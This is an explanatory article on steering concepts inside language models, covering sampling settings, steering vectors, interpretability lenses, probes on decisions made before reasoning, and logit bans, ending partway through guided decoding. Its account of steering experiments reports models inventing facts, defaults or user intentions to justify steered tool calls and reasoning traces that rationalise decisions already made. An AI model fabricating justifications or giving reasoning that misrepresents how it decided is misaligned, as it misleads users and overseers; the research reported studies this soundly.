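# Can sampling steer the concepts inside a language model, and what does forcing its output cost in accuracy?

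## How does a language model get from an internal concept to a chosen word?

A language model is a computer program that takes in text and gives a probability to every piece that could come next. Chat systems such as ChatGPT and Claude use such a model to build their answers one piece at a time. Software picks a piece according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The pieces, called tokens, are whole words or parts of words, and a vocabulary holds on the order of 10,000 to 100,000 of them. During training, an optimisation procedure adjusts billions of internal numbers, called parameters, until the model gives high probability to the text of a very large corpus. Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, points out that nothing in this training objective refers to the world. High probability means that a text is typical, and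 a typical text can be false.

Before the software picks a token, the model computes many intermediate numbers, which can already represent the idea that the coming words will express. Someone who wants to control the text can change those numbers or act only on the output. How much can they control the concepts in a text by acting only when each token is drawn or afterwards? And how much accuracy does a model lose when someone forces it into text, or into an internal state, that it would not have reached by itself?

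### From text to probabilities

A tokeniser first splits a prompt, such as "The capital of France is", into tokens. For each token, the model looks up a stored vector, a list of a few thousand numbers, and adds a code for the token's position. The result is the first hidden state at that position. A hidden state, or activation, is the vector the model holds at one layer and one position in the text. Each layer updates it in two steps. First, attention brings in information from other positions, which no other operation does. Then a small network transforms each position separately. Both steps add their result to the existing vector, and researchers call this running total the residual stream.

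*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a study of the inner workings of Claude models, describes how the hidden state at each position changes across layers. At the first layer, it encodes little more than the token at that position. At the last, a single matrix multiplication turns it into scores for the next token. Each position attends only to itself and earlier positions, so changing the hidden state at one position can affect only that position and later ones.

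The final multiplication compares the last hidden state h with a vector u_w that the model stores for each token w. The score, or logit, is their inner product:

z_w = h · u_w

Logits can be any real numbers. A function named softmax turns them into probabilities, which are positive and add up to one:

p(w) = exp(z_w) / (sum of exp(z) over the whole vocabulary)

If the vocabulary had only three tokens, with logits 2, 1 and 0, the exponentials would be 7.39, 2.72 and 1, and the probabilities would be 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

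The steps so far are deterministic, so the same text always gives the same logits. Randomness enters when the software draws a token. Aboulalaâ compares the draw to throwing a dart at a line of length one, divided into a segment for each token that is as long as the token's probability. The dart is equally likely to land anywhere on the line, and the segment it hits determines the next token. In software, the dart is a random number between 0 and 1 that carries no information about language. The software adds the chosen token to the text and runs the network again to produce the next one.

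Sampling passes only the token's identity to the next forward pass. The text is the same whether "Paris" was sampled at a probability of 0.95 or 0.05, so the model computes the same hidden states from it.

### Temperature, top-k and top-p

Most systems adjust the softmax probabilities before drawing a token. Training penalises a model heavily for giving almost no probability to text that occurs in the corpus, but only indirectly for giving a little to text that does not, so a long tail of unlikely tokens keeps some probability. Aboulalaâ takes 3% as a typical total probability for this tail. At that rate, the chance of generating 500 tokens without drawing any from the tail is about two in ten million. Once a tail token is drawn, every later token depends on it.

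Temperature divides all logits by a number T before softmax. At T = 0.5 the three probabilities above become 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02, and at T = 2 they become 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19. As T approaches zero, sampling picks the top token every time, which is greedy decoding. At any temperature above zero, the ranking stays the same and every token can still be drawn, so temperature alone does not remove the tail of unlikely tokens.

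Truncation removes unlikely tokens before the model's next token is sampled. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens, sets the probabilities of the others to zero and rescales what remains. Top-p, or nucleus, sampling keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, often 0.9 or 0.95. *Control the Temperature* (2025) attributes top-k to Fan and colleagues (2018) and top-p to Holtzman and colleagues (2020). A fixed k can keep too many tokens in some contexts and too few in others. After "The capital of France is", one token holds nearly all the probability, so k = 50 keeps 49 poor candidates. After "The story begins with", k = 50 may exclude good ones. The survey *Beyond Tokens* (2026) gives these opposite failures as the reason for top-p, whose set grows and shrinks with the shape of the distribution.

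In the toy example, top-p at 0.9 keeps the first two tokens (0.67 + 0.24 = 0.91) and rescales them to 0.73 and 0.27. Software usually applies temperature before top-p, and this order can change which tokens remain. At T = 2, the first two tokens sum to only 0.81, so top-p also keeps the third.

The APIs of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google use a temperature of 1 by default, according to Aboulalaâ, while the Chinese developer DeepSeek reports a temperature of 0.6 with a top-p of 0.95. Some newer models do not let users choose these settings. Claude Opus 4.7 no longer supports temperature, top-p or top-k, according to OpenRouter, a service that resells access to many models. Users can steer such a model from outside mainly by changing the prompt or choosing among its answers.

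### Concepts as directions

Most research on steering assumes that a concept, such as politeness or Paris, corresponds to a direction in the space of hidden states. This assumption is known as the linear representation hypothesis. No single entry in a hidden state represents the concept. If d is a vector of length one in the concept's direction, the strength of the concept in a hidden state h is the projection h · d. The direction can therefore be used both to detect the concept and to change it, as *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) explains. An earlier form of the idea appeared in systems that stored one vector per word. In the classic example, which Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) cite in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, subtracting "queen" from "king" gives roughly the same vector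 as subtracting "woman" from "man".

How much of a model works this way is an open question. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) distinguishes a weak hypothesis, that some features are approximately directions, from a strong one, that all or the vast majority are. The weak hypothesis is enough for steering a particular concept, provided that concept is one of the features that are approximately directions.

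A probe is a simple classifier that reads a property from a model's hidden states. To build one for politeness, a researcher runs polite and impolite sentences through the model, records the hidden state h at a chosen layer and position, and fits weights a and a constant b so that a · h + b is positive for polite sentences and negative for impolite ones. If the probe also classifies new sentences correctly, the hidden states contain information about politeness, but the model may not use that information to choose words. Testing whether it does requires changing the hidden state and checking whether the output changes.

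The usual way of doing so starts from the same two sets of examples. The steering vector is the difference between their mean hidden states at one layer, and the intervention adds a multiple of it:

v = (mean of h over examples with the concept) − (mean of h over examples without it)

h' = h + αv

The number α sets the strength of the push, and a negative α pushes away from the concept. Suppose each hidden state has only two numbers, and the hidden states average (3, 1) for polite sentences and (1, 1) for impolite ones. Then v is the difference, (2, 0). With α = 0.5, adding αv changes a hidden state of (1.5, 4) to (2.5, 4).

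*AI Steerability 360* (Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2026), a software toolkit from IBM, includes contrastive activation addition, a widely used version of this recipe. The method takes pairs of prompts, one with a completion that shows the behaviour and one with a completion that does not, and averages the differences between their hidden states, by default at the last token. During generation, it adds the resulting vector at every position after the user's prompt. The paper's worked example aims to make a Llama 2 chat model less sycophantic (less ready to agree with whatever the user believes) by adding the sycophancy vector at layer 15 with a multiplier of −10.

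The effect of adding αv depends a good deal on the layer. At the last layer, ignoring a rescaling step called normalisation, it only adds a bias of α(v · u_w) to each logit, because no later position attends to that layer's output. At an earlier layer, the rest of the network computes with the altered vector, and later positions can use it through attention.

A steering vector may also contain more than its label suggests. Models represent many features in overlapping directions, which is called superposition, and *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) warns that a direction estimated from limited examples can pick up other factors that co-occur with the concept. If the polite sentences were also longer, v partly represents length. *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* (2026) makes the more radical claim that probes expose statistics of the model's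 own distribution of answers, and that steering reshapes that distribution. A direction would then match a human concept only to the extent that the human labels align with the distribution. The formulas would stay the same, but successful steering along v would be weaker evidence that the model has the concept the researcher had in mind.

### Where one can intervene

Miehling and colleagues sort steering methods by the part of the system they change: the input, the model's weights or architecture, its internal state, or its output. Changing the weights produces a different model. If the weights stay fixed and the output category is divided more finely, there are five places to intervene.

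| Place | What changes | Relation to the draw |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The text that the model reads before it answers | Before; every later hidden state depends on it |
| Hidden states | h becomes h + αv at one or more layers | Before; the remaining layers and the logits respond |
| Logits | Chosen tokens gain or lose probability | Before, but after the hidden states for that token are complete |
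| Choice among texts | Software generates several partial or finished continuations and keeps one | After |
| Inserted text | Someone else's tokens go into the model's answer | After the earlier draws and in place of the next ones |

A logit bias is the simplest case of the third kind. In *Steering Language Models Before They Speak*, An, Park and colleagues (2026) add a constant to the logits of tokens that are typical of, say, polite writing and already rank among the model's top candidates. In the toy example, adding 1.5 to the third token's logit raises its probability from 0.09 to 0.31. Constrained decoding is the extreme form. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) describes the version that follows a grammar, such as the rules of the JSON data format. At each step, every token that would make the output invalid gets probability zero.

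Output-level steering means changing the logits or choosing among generated texts. Neither changes the hidden states behind the current token, which is the reason to think sampling steers a concept only partly. However, the chosen token becomes input for the next pass, as does any inserted text. The most common form of insertion is the prefill, in which someone other than the model writes the first words of the reply and the model continues from there.

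### Text that the model would not have produced

In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) call an intervention on-policy if the model could plausibly have produced the inserted text from the text before it, and off-policy otherwise. Their examples of off-policy text include handwritten sentences and sentences that the same model wrote in a different context, so the label depends on the context as well as the sentence. Sampling twenty continuations and keeping one that expresses doubt is on-policy, while typing in a doubt by hand is usually off-policy.

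Output is out-of-distribution when the unmodified model gives it a very low probability in that context, after allowing for length. A hundred tokens drawn at a probability of 0.45 each have a joint probability of about 2 in 10^35, yet such a text may be entirely ordinary for the model. The comparison should therefore use probability per token, which is far lower for out-of-distribution text than for the model's own samples.

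Adding a vector v to a hidden state h with a large scale α can produce an off-manifold state, one unlike any that the model reaches when it processes ordinary text. Inserted text cannot add an arbitrary vector to a hidden state, because the model still computes every hidden state from tokens.

For the distance between the model's usual behaviour and its behaviour under control, researchers often use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If P is the original distribution and Q the new one,

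D(Q‖P) = sum over outcomes of Q × ln(Q/P)

The result is in nats because the formula uses natural logarithms, and it is zero only when the two distributions are equal. Suppose a model answers "Yes" with probability 0.9 and "No" with probability 0.1, and steering changes both probabilities to 0.5. The divergence is 0.5 ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.1), or about 0.51 nats. In the other direction, D(P‖Q), it is about 0.37 nats, so anyone reporting a figure has to make the order clear.

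Forcing a single outcome gives a divergence D(Q‖P) of −ln p, where p is the probability that the outcome had before. The divergence is 0.11 nats for forcing "Yes" and 2.30 for forcing "No". The same formula covers truncation and constrained decoding, with p as the total probability of the tokens that remain. Top-p at 0.9 therefore produces a divergence of at most 0.11 nats per token, while a grammar that leaves only tokens with a total probability of 1% produces 4.6 nats at that step. The expected divergences at each step add up over a whole text, so many small changes can make a model's output diverge as much from its usual distribution as one large change.

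KL divergence measures how far forcing a word shifts the model's output distribution, not whether the shift makes the answer more accurate. Forcing "No" shifts it by 2.30 nats whether that corrects a likely mistake or introduces an error.

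## Are concepts settled inside the model before the words appear?

Output-level steering changes which token is chosen but not the hidden states behind it, so its effect depends on what those states already contain. If a model represents the end of a sentence before it writes the first word, changing that word may not change the ending. If the concept forms only as the text grows, each sampled token could change it.

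### Reading words from the middle layers

Researchers can compare an earlier layer's activations with the token vectors u_w, as the model does at its final layer. This method, called the logit lens, works well only near the end of the network, because earlier layers represent the same information in different coordinates. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduces a correction called the Jacobian lens.

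A Jacobian is a table of sensitivities. Suppose that adding 0.01 to the second number of a middle-layer hidden state raises the fifth number of the final hidden state by 0.03. The matching entry in the table is 3, and the full table has an entry for every such pair of numbers. These sensitivities differ from one text to another, so the researchers average them over a thousand prompts that resemble training text. Within each prompt they also average over the position t where the change begins and over every position t' from t onwards:

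J = average of ∂h_final(t') / ∂h(t)

A single prompt's Jacobian reflects both a state's general tendency to make the model output "orange" and the specific role of oranges in that prompt. The average mainly keeps the general tendency. Because it also includes later positions, it covers words the model might output some time after the current one.

To make a readout, the researchers multiply a hidden state h by the J of its layer and treat the result as if it had come from the last layer:

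readout = softmax(U · norm(J h))

Here U is the matrix whose rows are the token vectors u_w, and norm is the usual normalisation. The highest-scoring tokens are the words that the state tends to make the model say, now or later. Apart from the normalisation, each token's score is the inner product of h with one fixed vector, so the lens gives a concept direction for every token at every layer without labelled examples. The lens has no single direction for a concept that takes several tokens to name, and it replaces the rest of the network with a linear approximation.

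Given one test prompt, "Count to five and introspect deeply," Claude Sonnet 4.5 answers by counting to five. But in the middle layers, the readout ranks "thoughts", "AI" and "consciousness" near the top, along with "halfway" and "done", which track the count's progress and appear in neither the prompt nor the answer. In the last few layers, the next token of the count replaces these words.

This switch is general. In roughly the first third of the network, the readouts are mostly noise. Between about 38% and 92% of the depth, they contain abstract words that persist from one position to the next, and after that their match with the next token rises steeply. The study calls these last layers the "motor" part of the network, by analogy with the brain areas that drive movement. A logit bias acts after this switch, when the final hidden state mainly represents the next token.

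To test when an interpretation becomes fixed within a single pass, the researchers also replaced a country's name in an ordinary sentence with a weighted mixture of the input vectors for two countries. In the early layers, the hidden state varied smoothly with the weighting. From about 38% of the way through the layers, it lay close to one country or the other and jumped between them when the weighting crossed a threshold. In this artificial case, the model resolved the ambiguity well before the software sampled a token.

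### Holding one concept while writing about another

The hidden states can also contain a concept unrelated to the text being written. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, researchers told Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall". They applied the lens at "ook", a fragment of "crookedly". The top word was "orange" across a range of layers, and "fruit", "imagine" and "thinking" appeared at others. The last layers showed "edly", which completes the word.

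When the model was told to work out 3² − 2 while copying the same sentence, the readout at the same fragment changed across the layers from "arithmetic" to "nine" to "seven" and then, as before, to "edly". The model had done the calculation in earlier layers while copying an unrelated word, but the output probabilities at that position showed no sign of it.

Over many trials of this kind, the target concept almost never appeared in the readout without an instruction about it. It appeared in a substantial share of trials when the model was told to think about it, and still appeared, though less often, when the model was told to ignore it. The copied sentence never mentions fruit, so a readout of "orange" is weak evidence about what the model will write next. Stronger evidence has to come from cases where changing the concept changes the words.

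### Swapping a planned word

In rhymed verse, the last word of a line limits the words before it. Lindsey and colleagues (2025) showed in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* that Claude plans rhyme words before it completes a line of poetry. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* tests a planned rhyme by changing it. Given the line "The soldier marched into the night", the model continued with "Prepared to face the coming fight." The lens already showed "fight" at the start of the second line.

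The researchers then swapped "fight" and "light" inside the hidden states. They measured how much of each word's lens direction a state contained and exchanged the two amounts. A state with 5 units of "fight" and 1 of "light" would end up with 1 and 5, and nothing outside those two directions would change. After the swap, the line ended in "morning light". The word before the rhyme had changed from "coming" to "morning", so the planned ending had influenced an earlier word. This single couplet shows that such planning can happen, but not how often it does.

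The study also tested a wider set of facts that a model must infer to reach an answer. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a model has to identify a spider, a word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Swapping "spider" for "ant" inside the model changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 such prompts, with replacements drawn at random from the same category, the answer that matched the replacement became the most probable one in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and in 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

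Swapping the animals took effect about 17% earlier in the network than swapping the numbers, which fits a model that first identifies the animal and then looks up how many legs it has. If the "spider" direction simply contained some "8", both swaps should take effect at the same depth.

The swaps fail fairly often. In another test, the researchers swapped one country, month, animal or number word for another across sixteen kinds of question, such as a country's capital, language and continent. The intended answer was the model's top answer in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when they doubled the strength of the swap. Swaps failed more often when the lens had detected the original concept only weakly. Country names worked best and number words worst, either because the model processes small numbers differently or because the lens has the wrong directions for them.

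### Decisions before the reasoning begins

Many current models write a reasoning trace before they answer, and the trace reads as if the model were using it to reach a decision. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) tested whether this is so for tool calls, in which a model asks an outside program to do something, such as look up the weather. They chose tool calls because the model either makes the call or does not.

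They recorded hidden states from two open reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, at several points from just before the first reasoning token to the end of the trace. They trained a separate probe at each point and layer to predict whether the model would end up calling a tool. The requests came from two benchmarks, When2Call and a set built from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL). They measured the probes by AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a randomly chosen case with a tool call higher than a randomly chosen case without one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect probe gives 1.

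Before the model generated any reasoning tokens, the best probes scored above 0.9 in all four combinations of model and benchmark, and above 0.95 in three. The score then fell, reaching a low about 5% of the way through the reasoning trace, and returned to nearly 1 by the end. Esakkiraja and colleagues suggest that the reasoning introduces uncertainty. But the drop may simply reflect where the probe reads the model. Just before the reasoning, it reads at a fixed point in the format. At 5% of the way in, it may land on any word, and the decision may be harder to detect there with a linear probe.

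The probe may also score high before the reasoning without detecting a decision. Some When2Call requests come with no tools, and in half of the BFCL design the available tools do not fit the request. A hidden state that represents "no suitable tool" would predict the decision very well even if the model had not made it yet.

*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) reports a similar test on yes-or-no questions. The researchers used five instruction-tuned Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. The four tasks asked whether a sentence contains an anachronism, whether a conclusion follows from premises, whether an action is socially acceptable and whether a statement about sports is plausible. The prompt ended with "Let's think step by step:", and the researchers read the activations at the colon, before the model wrote any reasoning.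 For each task, they used 500 questions to compute the probe direction, which was the difference between the mean activations for cases that ended in "yes" and cases that ended in "no". They then tested it on another 500 questions. They shuffled which answer was option A and which was B, so the probe could not succeed by predicting a letter.

| Task | AUROC before the reasoning, across the five models |
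|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 0.99–1.00 |
| Social acceptability | 0.99–1.00 |
| Sports plausibility | 0.81–0.96 |
| Logical deduction | 0.69–0.88 |

Logical deduction is the exception, and it is also the task on which written reasoning helped most, raising the accuracy of Gemma 2 9B from 65% to 90%. On anachronisms, the same model scored 87% without reasoning and 88% with it. The model can spot an anachronism, such as an iPhone at Iwo Jima, without working through any steps, so its answer can be read right away. Logical deduction requires it to combine several premises, so much of the answer has not yet formed before it reasons in writing.

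### Pushing the decision the other way

To test whether the early signal matters, Esakkiraja and colleagues built a steering vector from the hidden states before tool calls and before other replies, then added or subtracted it. They tried this on 100 new requests for each direction, model and benchmark. Their abstract reports that steering reversed 7% to 79% of decisions. These were the results at the highest strength, with reasoning switched on:

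| Model and benchmark | Tool calls prevented | Tool calls induced |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | 49% | 62% |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | 26% | 53% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | 11% | 21% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | 58% | 79% |

A control vector of similar size, taken from an unrelated true-or-false task, reversed no decisions. The effect therefore depends on the vector's direction, not just its size.

The reasoning traces usually supported the steered decision. In one example, a user asks the model to play the song "Baby Shark", and the only tool available sets the volume. Without steering, Qwen3-4B explains that it cannot play music. When steered towards a tool call, it still notes that the tool does not fit the request, but then sets the volume to 100. Two language models classified how the traces had changed. They agreed on 58 of the calls that steering induced in Qwen3-4B on When2Call, and in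 53 of these the trace invented a fact, a default value or a user intention to support the call.

Cox and colleagues also reversed answers by steering along their probe direction. As a control, they steered with a random vector of the same length at right angles to the probe, and the share of changed answers often levelled off near 50%. This is the rate expected on a balanced yes-or-no task when a disturbance has reduced the model to guessing. The probe direction did better than the random one in every case, most clearly in the largest model of each family, which was less affected by random vectors.

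The steered reasoning often had both false premises and faulty logic. A language model judged a sample of 200 traces that ended in a wrong, steered answer, checking whether the premises were true and whether the conclusion followed from them. In 108 traces, the premises were false and the conclusion did not follow. In 47, the steered model had made up premises that did support the answer, such as Lionel Messi being a basketball player. In 40, it stated true premises and then drew the opposite conclusion. The last two groups suggest that steering pushed the model towards a particular answer, but more than half of the sample is also consistent with general damage to its reasoning.

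Neither experiment intervened only before the reasoning began. Esakkiraja and colleagues computed their vector from that moment but added it while the model read the prompt and throughout its reply. Cox and colleagues added theirs at every position after the prompt, including the answer itself, and they acknowledge that part of the effect may come from pushing the answer token directly. Both studies show that a direction found before the reasoning can change the decision when it is added throughout the reply, but not that a change made only at that earlier moment would last.

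An experiment on quiz writing comes closer to that test. When language models write multiple-choice questions, many favour certain positions for the correct option. *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* (Tang, Duan and Cai, 2026) found that probes could partly predict the position from the question alone, before the model had written any options. The researchers then altered the hidden state at a single token of the question in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and let the model continue without further changes. In the best setting, about 22% of 200 questions that had the correct answer at A now had it at B. The early state therefore had some lasting influence, but most of the answers did not move to B.

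### When a readable concept has no effect

In one experiment from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a model used a readable concept for some tasks but not others. The model read eight short passages, each in a language that the text never named, and received four kinds of task. The name of the language appeared in the lens readout about equally often in all four. In one example, the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" inside the model. The model then answered "French" when asked which language the passage was in, and named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez when asked for a famous author in that language. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and detected a French sentence inserted into the Spanish text.

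The word "Spanish" appeared in the lens readout while the model wrote Spanish, but the writing did not depend on it, so the model evidently also represents the language in some form that the swap did not change. A lens readout can also miss information that the model uses. When the model wrapped text at a fixed width, it broke the lines in about the right place, but no line length appeared in the readout. The numbers appeared only when a question required the model to report the length or compute with it.

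The part of a concept vector that drives a model's report can be small. The researchers built vectors from the hidden states that follow prompts such as "Tell me about" a concept. They split each vector into a sparse combination of lens directions, which they call the J-space component, and a remainder. The J-space component accounted for only 6% to 7% of the vector's variance, but swapping it brought the intended word into the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for swapping the remainder at equal strength. A probe with access to the whole vector could therefore classify examples by information that has little to do with what the model says.

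The gap is widest for correctness. In *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026) trained a model with only 3 million parameters on an arithmetic puzzle in which the player combines six numbers to reach a target and can undo moves. For example, if the numbers are 3, 6, 10, 10, 50 and 75 and the target is 425, multiplying 6 by 75 leads to a dead end, while multiplying 10 by 50 and subtracting 75 solves the puzzle. The puzzle is useful because a program can determine at every step whether the target is still reachable.

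Probes predicted whether the final answer would be right clearly better than chance early in the trace, and with an AUROC of about 0.94 by the end. Nwadike and colleagues then looked for a direction that would make the model reason better. They tried probe weights, differences between mean hidden states, and vectors optimised to make correct answers more likely, in many parts of the network and at many points in the trace. None helped consistently. In a typical test on 256 puzzles, the difference of means corrected five answers and spoiled four, and the optimised vector corrected five and spoiled three. The steering did change the length of the traces and how often the model backtracked.

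A result from one tiny model on one puzzle does not rule out useful correctness directions in large models. Correctness also plausibly differs from a tool call, because a push towards "this is going well" does not specify an action, such as which two numbers to multiply, as a push towards "call a tool" does. A model could compute from its working an assessment of how well it is going without that assessment containing the better move.

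A concept is easy to detect once the model has written it, but Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *Where Steering Signals Come From*, found that hidden states recorded just before a behaviour begins make much better steering vectors than states from the answer itself. They tested three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on targets such as mentioning cats, sounding angry, refusing a request or talking nonsense. They added the vectors in the same way each time and varied only the hidden states used to build them. Vectors built from the last token of a prompt that asked for the behaviour had an average success rate of 0.476, compared with 0.198 for vectors built from averages over answers that displayed it.

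Style complicates the comparison, because a model in the middle of an emoji-heavy answer is also about to write more emojis. Ye and colleagues therefore added tasks such as naming an antonym, which end once the model writes the word. Vectors from just before the answer again steered far better than vectors from text that contained it. The success rates are the best from a search over layers and strengths, so they overstate what a user would get from one fixed setting. Vectors from before the answer still did better when the researchers chose the settings on separate questions. This supports the view that the state before a behaviour contains a preparation for it, and that a record of the same behaviour is less effective at producing it.

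### How firmly is an early decision held?

In the tool-call experiments, the decision a probe read before the reasoning matched the decision at the end of the trace in over 80% of cases. When2Call's reference answers call for a tool about 57% of the time, and two independent guesses that each chose a tool at that rate would agree in about 51% of cases. The early reading therefore contains a good deal of information about the final decision, but differs from it in up to a fifth of cases.

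Some of those disagreements will be errors by the early probe, and others will be real changes in the model's decision. Agreement figures cannot separate the two, because Esakkiraja and colleagues trained the early probes to predict the final decision, so a real change would also count as a probe error. The early state is best understood as a leaning that varies in strength. For the "Baby Shark" request, the probe gave a tool call a probability of 0.16. Steering can overturn even a strong leaning. The probe scored a request for a hair salon at 0.9992, but the steered model's output raised concerns about the format of the city's name, and the model made no call.

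Reasoning seems to help make a decision changeable. At the highest strength on When2Call, steering induced tool calls in 62% of cases when Qwen3-4B reasoned first and in 29% when it did not. It prevented calls in 49% and 18% of cases, respectively. If the reasoning only put an existing decision into words, it would probably make little difference. Reasoning gives the added vector more positions at which to act and produces text the model can build on.

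Cox and colleagues tested whether answers depended on the written reasoning by replacing that reasoning in cases the model had answered correctly. When they replaced it with dots, at most 20% of answers changed in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task. The model could therefore do without the text, but it may have computed the answer at the end rather than beforehand. When they replaced it with reasoning that implied the opposite answer, 52% to 78% of answers changed on the anachronisms task, where the early probes were almost perfect. So contrary text could change even a clearly readable answer. On social acceptability, where the probes did equally well, only 10% to 38% changed.

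Writing out intermediate results can also reduce a model's need to settle them in its hidden states beforehand. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes an experiment that removed the ten strongest lens directions at each position, sparing those for words the model was about to say. Accuracy on questions with an unspoken intermediate step fell sharply, and almost to zero in the heaviest version. Performance on school mathematics problems fell much less when the model wrote out its steps than when it answered directly.

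Models trained to reason may therefore have their answers less settled before they start writing, but the evidence is mixed. In GPT-OSS 20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, Cox and colleagues found weaker early signals on every task except anachronisms, where the AUROC still exceeded 0.9. Even on that task, steering changed hardly any answers. They suspect that the final answer in such models depends more on the reasoning text. Esakkiraja and colleagues had left the same model out of their steering tests because they expected its mixture-of-experts architecture to need a different steering technique. The failure to change its answers may be due as much to the steering method as to how the model reaches them.

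## How far can changing next-word probabilities steer a concept?

Changing the next-token probabilities is a late intervention. By then, the middle layers may already represent a planned rhyme or a decision to call a tool, but the choice of token can still affect what follows. The argument for partial control has five steps:

1. The model computes the hidden states at a position from the text so far, before the software draws the next token.
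2. The sampling software works only on the logits. Changing them leaves the hidden states that produced them as they were.
3. The drawn token becomes the model's next input. The new hidden states depend on that token, but through attention they also depend on the states at earlier positions, which stay the same.
4. A different token changes which concepts the later states represent.
5. A concept reaches the text through the tokens that express it, so favouring or suppressing those tokens strengthens or weakens the concept.

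Steps 1 to 3 follow from the architecture, so they hold for any model of this kind. Steps 4 and 5 are empirical, and how far they hold varies with the concept. In the couplet about the soldier, for example, banning "fight" at the end of the line would not change the earlier word "coming", even though the plan to end on "fight" had influenced it.

Changing next-word probabilities can produce any text, because softmax gives every token a probability above zero and a large enough bias at each step can force the token you want. This works if someone already knows the exact words. Steering a concept means letting the model find the words, and the difficulty is knowing which tokens to favour at each step and by how much.

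### The arithmetic of a logit bias

Adding δ to one token's logit multiplies its exponential by e^δ and leaves all the others alone. The token's odds, p/(1 − p), therefore grow by the same factor:

p'/(1 − p') = e^δ · p/(1 − p)

A token with a probability of 1% has odds of 1 to 99. A bias of 3 multiplies those odds by about 20, which raises the probability to about 17%.

| Bias δ | Odds multiplied by | A 1% token becomes | A 50% token becomes |
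|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 4.5 | 4.3% | 82% |
| 3 | 20 | 17% | 95% |
| 6 | 403 | 80% | 99.8% |

The same bias usually applies at every step. At δ = 6, a poorly fitting word with a probability of 1% would be drawn four times out of five, and the same could happen at the next position. *DLM-SWAI* (An and Han, 2026) shows the effect in diffusion language models, which start from a row of blanks and fill them in over several passes instead of writing from left to right. An and Han scored each token by how typical it is of polite writing, multiplied the score by a strength setting and added the result to the token's logit. At a strength of 2, which can add as much as 16 to a logit, the polite version of a question about a video game began "for you please for for you for you". For their main tests, they used strengths of 0.5 and 0.7, which add at most 4 and 5.6.

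### Concepts with many wordings

A bias on a few tokens also misses other ways of expressing the same idea. Suppose the next word could be "dog", "puppy", "hound", "terrier" or "pet", each with a probability of 2%. Banning "dog" lowers the chance that the next word refers to the animal only from 10% to 8.2%, because rescaling makes the other four words slightly more likely. The model can also still describe the animal in a phrase that contains none of these words.

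The party game Taboo can test this, because players must describe a target word without using the most obvious related words. In *Don't Say It!*, Candussio, Padovani and colleagues (2026) gave language models 194 Italian Taboo cards. Without a list of the forbidden words, Gemma 3 4B followed the rules in only 34% of its descriptions.

The researchers then enforced the rules during decoding, in two ways. The first method listed every token that shared a stem with a forbidden word and set its logit to minus infinity throughout. The second let the model write freely, checked each word as soon as it was complete, and, if the word broke the rules, went back and blocked its first token. Of Gemma's descriptions, 98.5% complied under the first method and 96.4% under the second. Nearly all the failures used the target word itself, which neither method banned.

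The descriptions still sometimes conveyed the target. The researchers had a model read each description and checked whether the target's first token was among its ten most probable guesses. With Gemma as the guesser, it was for 17.0% of the descriptions Gemma had written under the word-by-word ban and 11.3% of those it had written after a prompt listed the forbidden words. With OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b as the guesser, the figures were 8.8% and 3.6%. Human guessers found the target from 38% of descriptions written under a ban and 23% of those written after a prompt, but only eight people took part, and they made 160 guesses in total, spread over several conditions.

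Candussio and colleagues suggest that a ban forces the model to use less obvious but more precise paraphrases, while prompting makes its descriptions cautious and therefore vague. Leaks may explain part of the gap, since the target is easy to guess from a description that contains it. Up to 3.6% of Gemma's descriptions under the word-by-word ban may have contained the target. Still, the bans clearly did not remove the concept, although they blocked the words almost perfectly.

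Bans can also remove too much. One card lists the phrase "per la miseria", and the stem-based method treated "per" (for) and "la" (the) as forbidden words. For that card it blocked 2,171 tokens from a vocabulary of about 262,000, compared with an average of 469 per card. The blocked tokens included common prepositions and unrelated words such as "larghezza" (width).

Changing the logits is a good way to keep particular words out, though. When the researchers also steered Gemma's hidden states away from directions associated with the forbidden words, without listing the words in the prompt, over 40% of the resulting descriptions still broke the rules.

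### Guided decoding

A fixed bias raises the score of "please" by the same amount in every context, whether the text so far is "Could you" or "The comedian tried to". Guided decoding instead recalculates the bias at every step, based on how likely the text is to express the concept with each possible next token.

Let x be the text so far, w a candidate for the next token and c the event that the finished text expresses the concept. Bayes' rule gives

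p(w | x, c) = p(w | x) · p(c | x, w) / p(c | x)

The denominator is the same for every candidate, so it only rescales the result:

p(w | x, c) ∝ p(w | x) · p(c | x, w)

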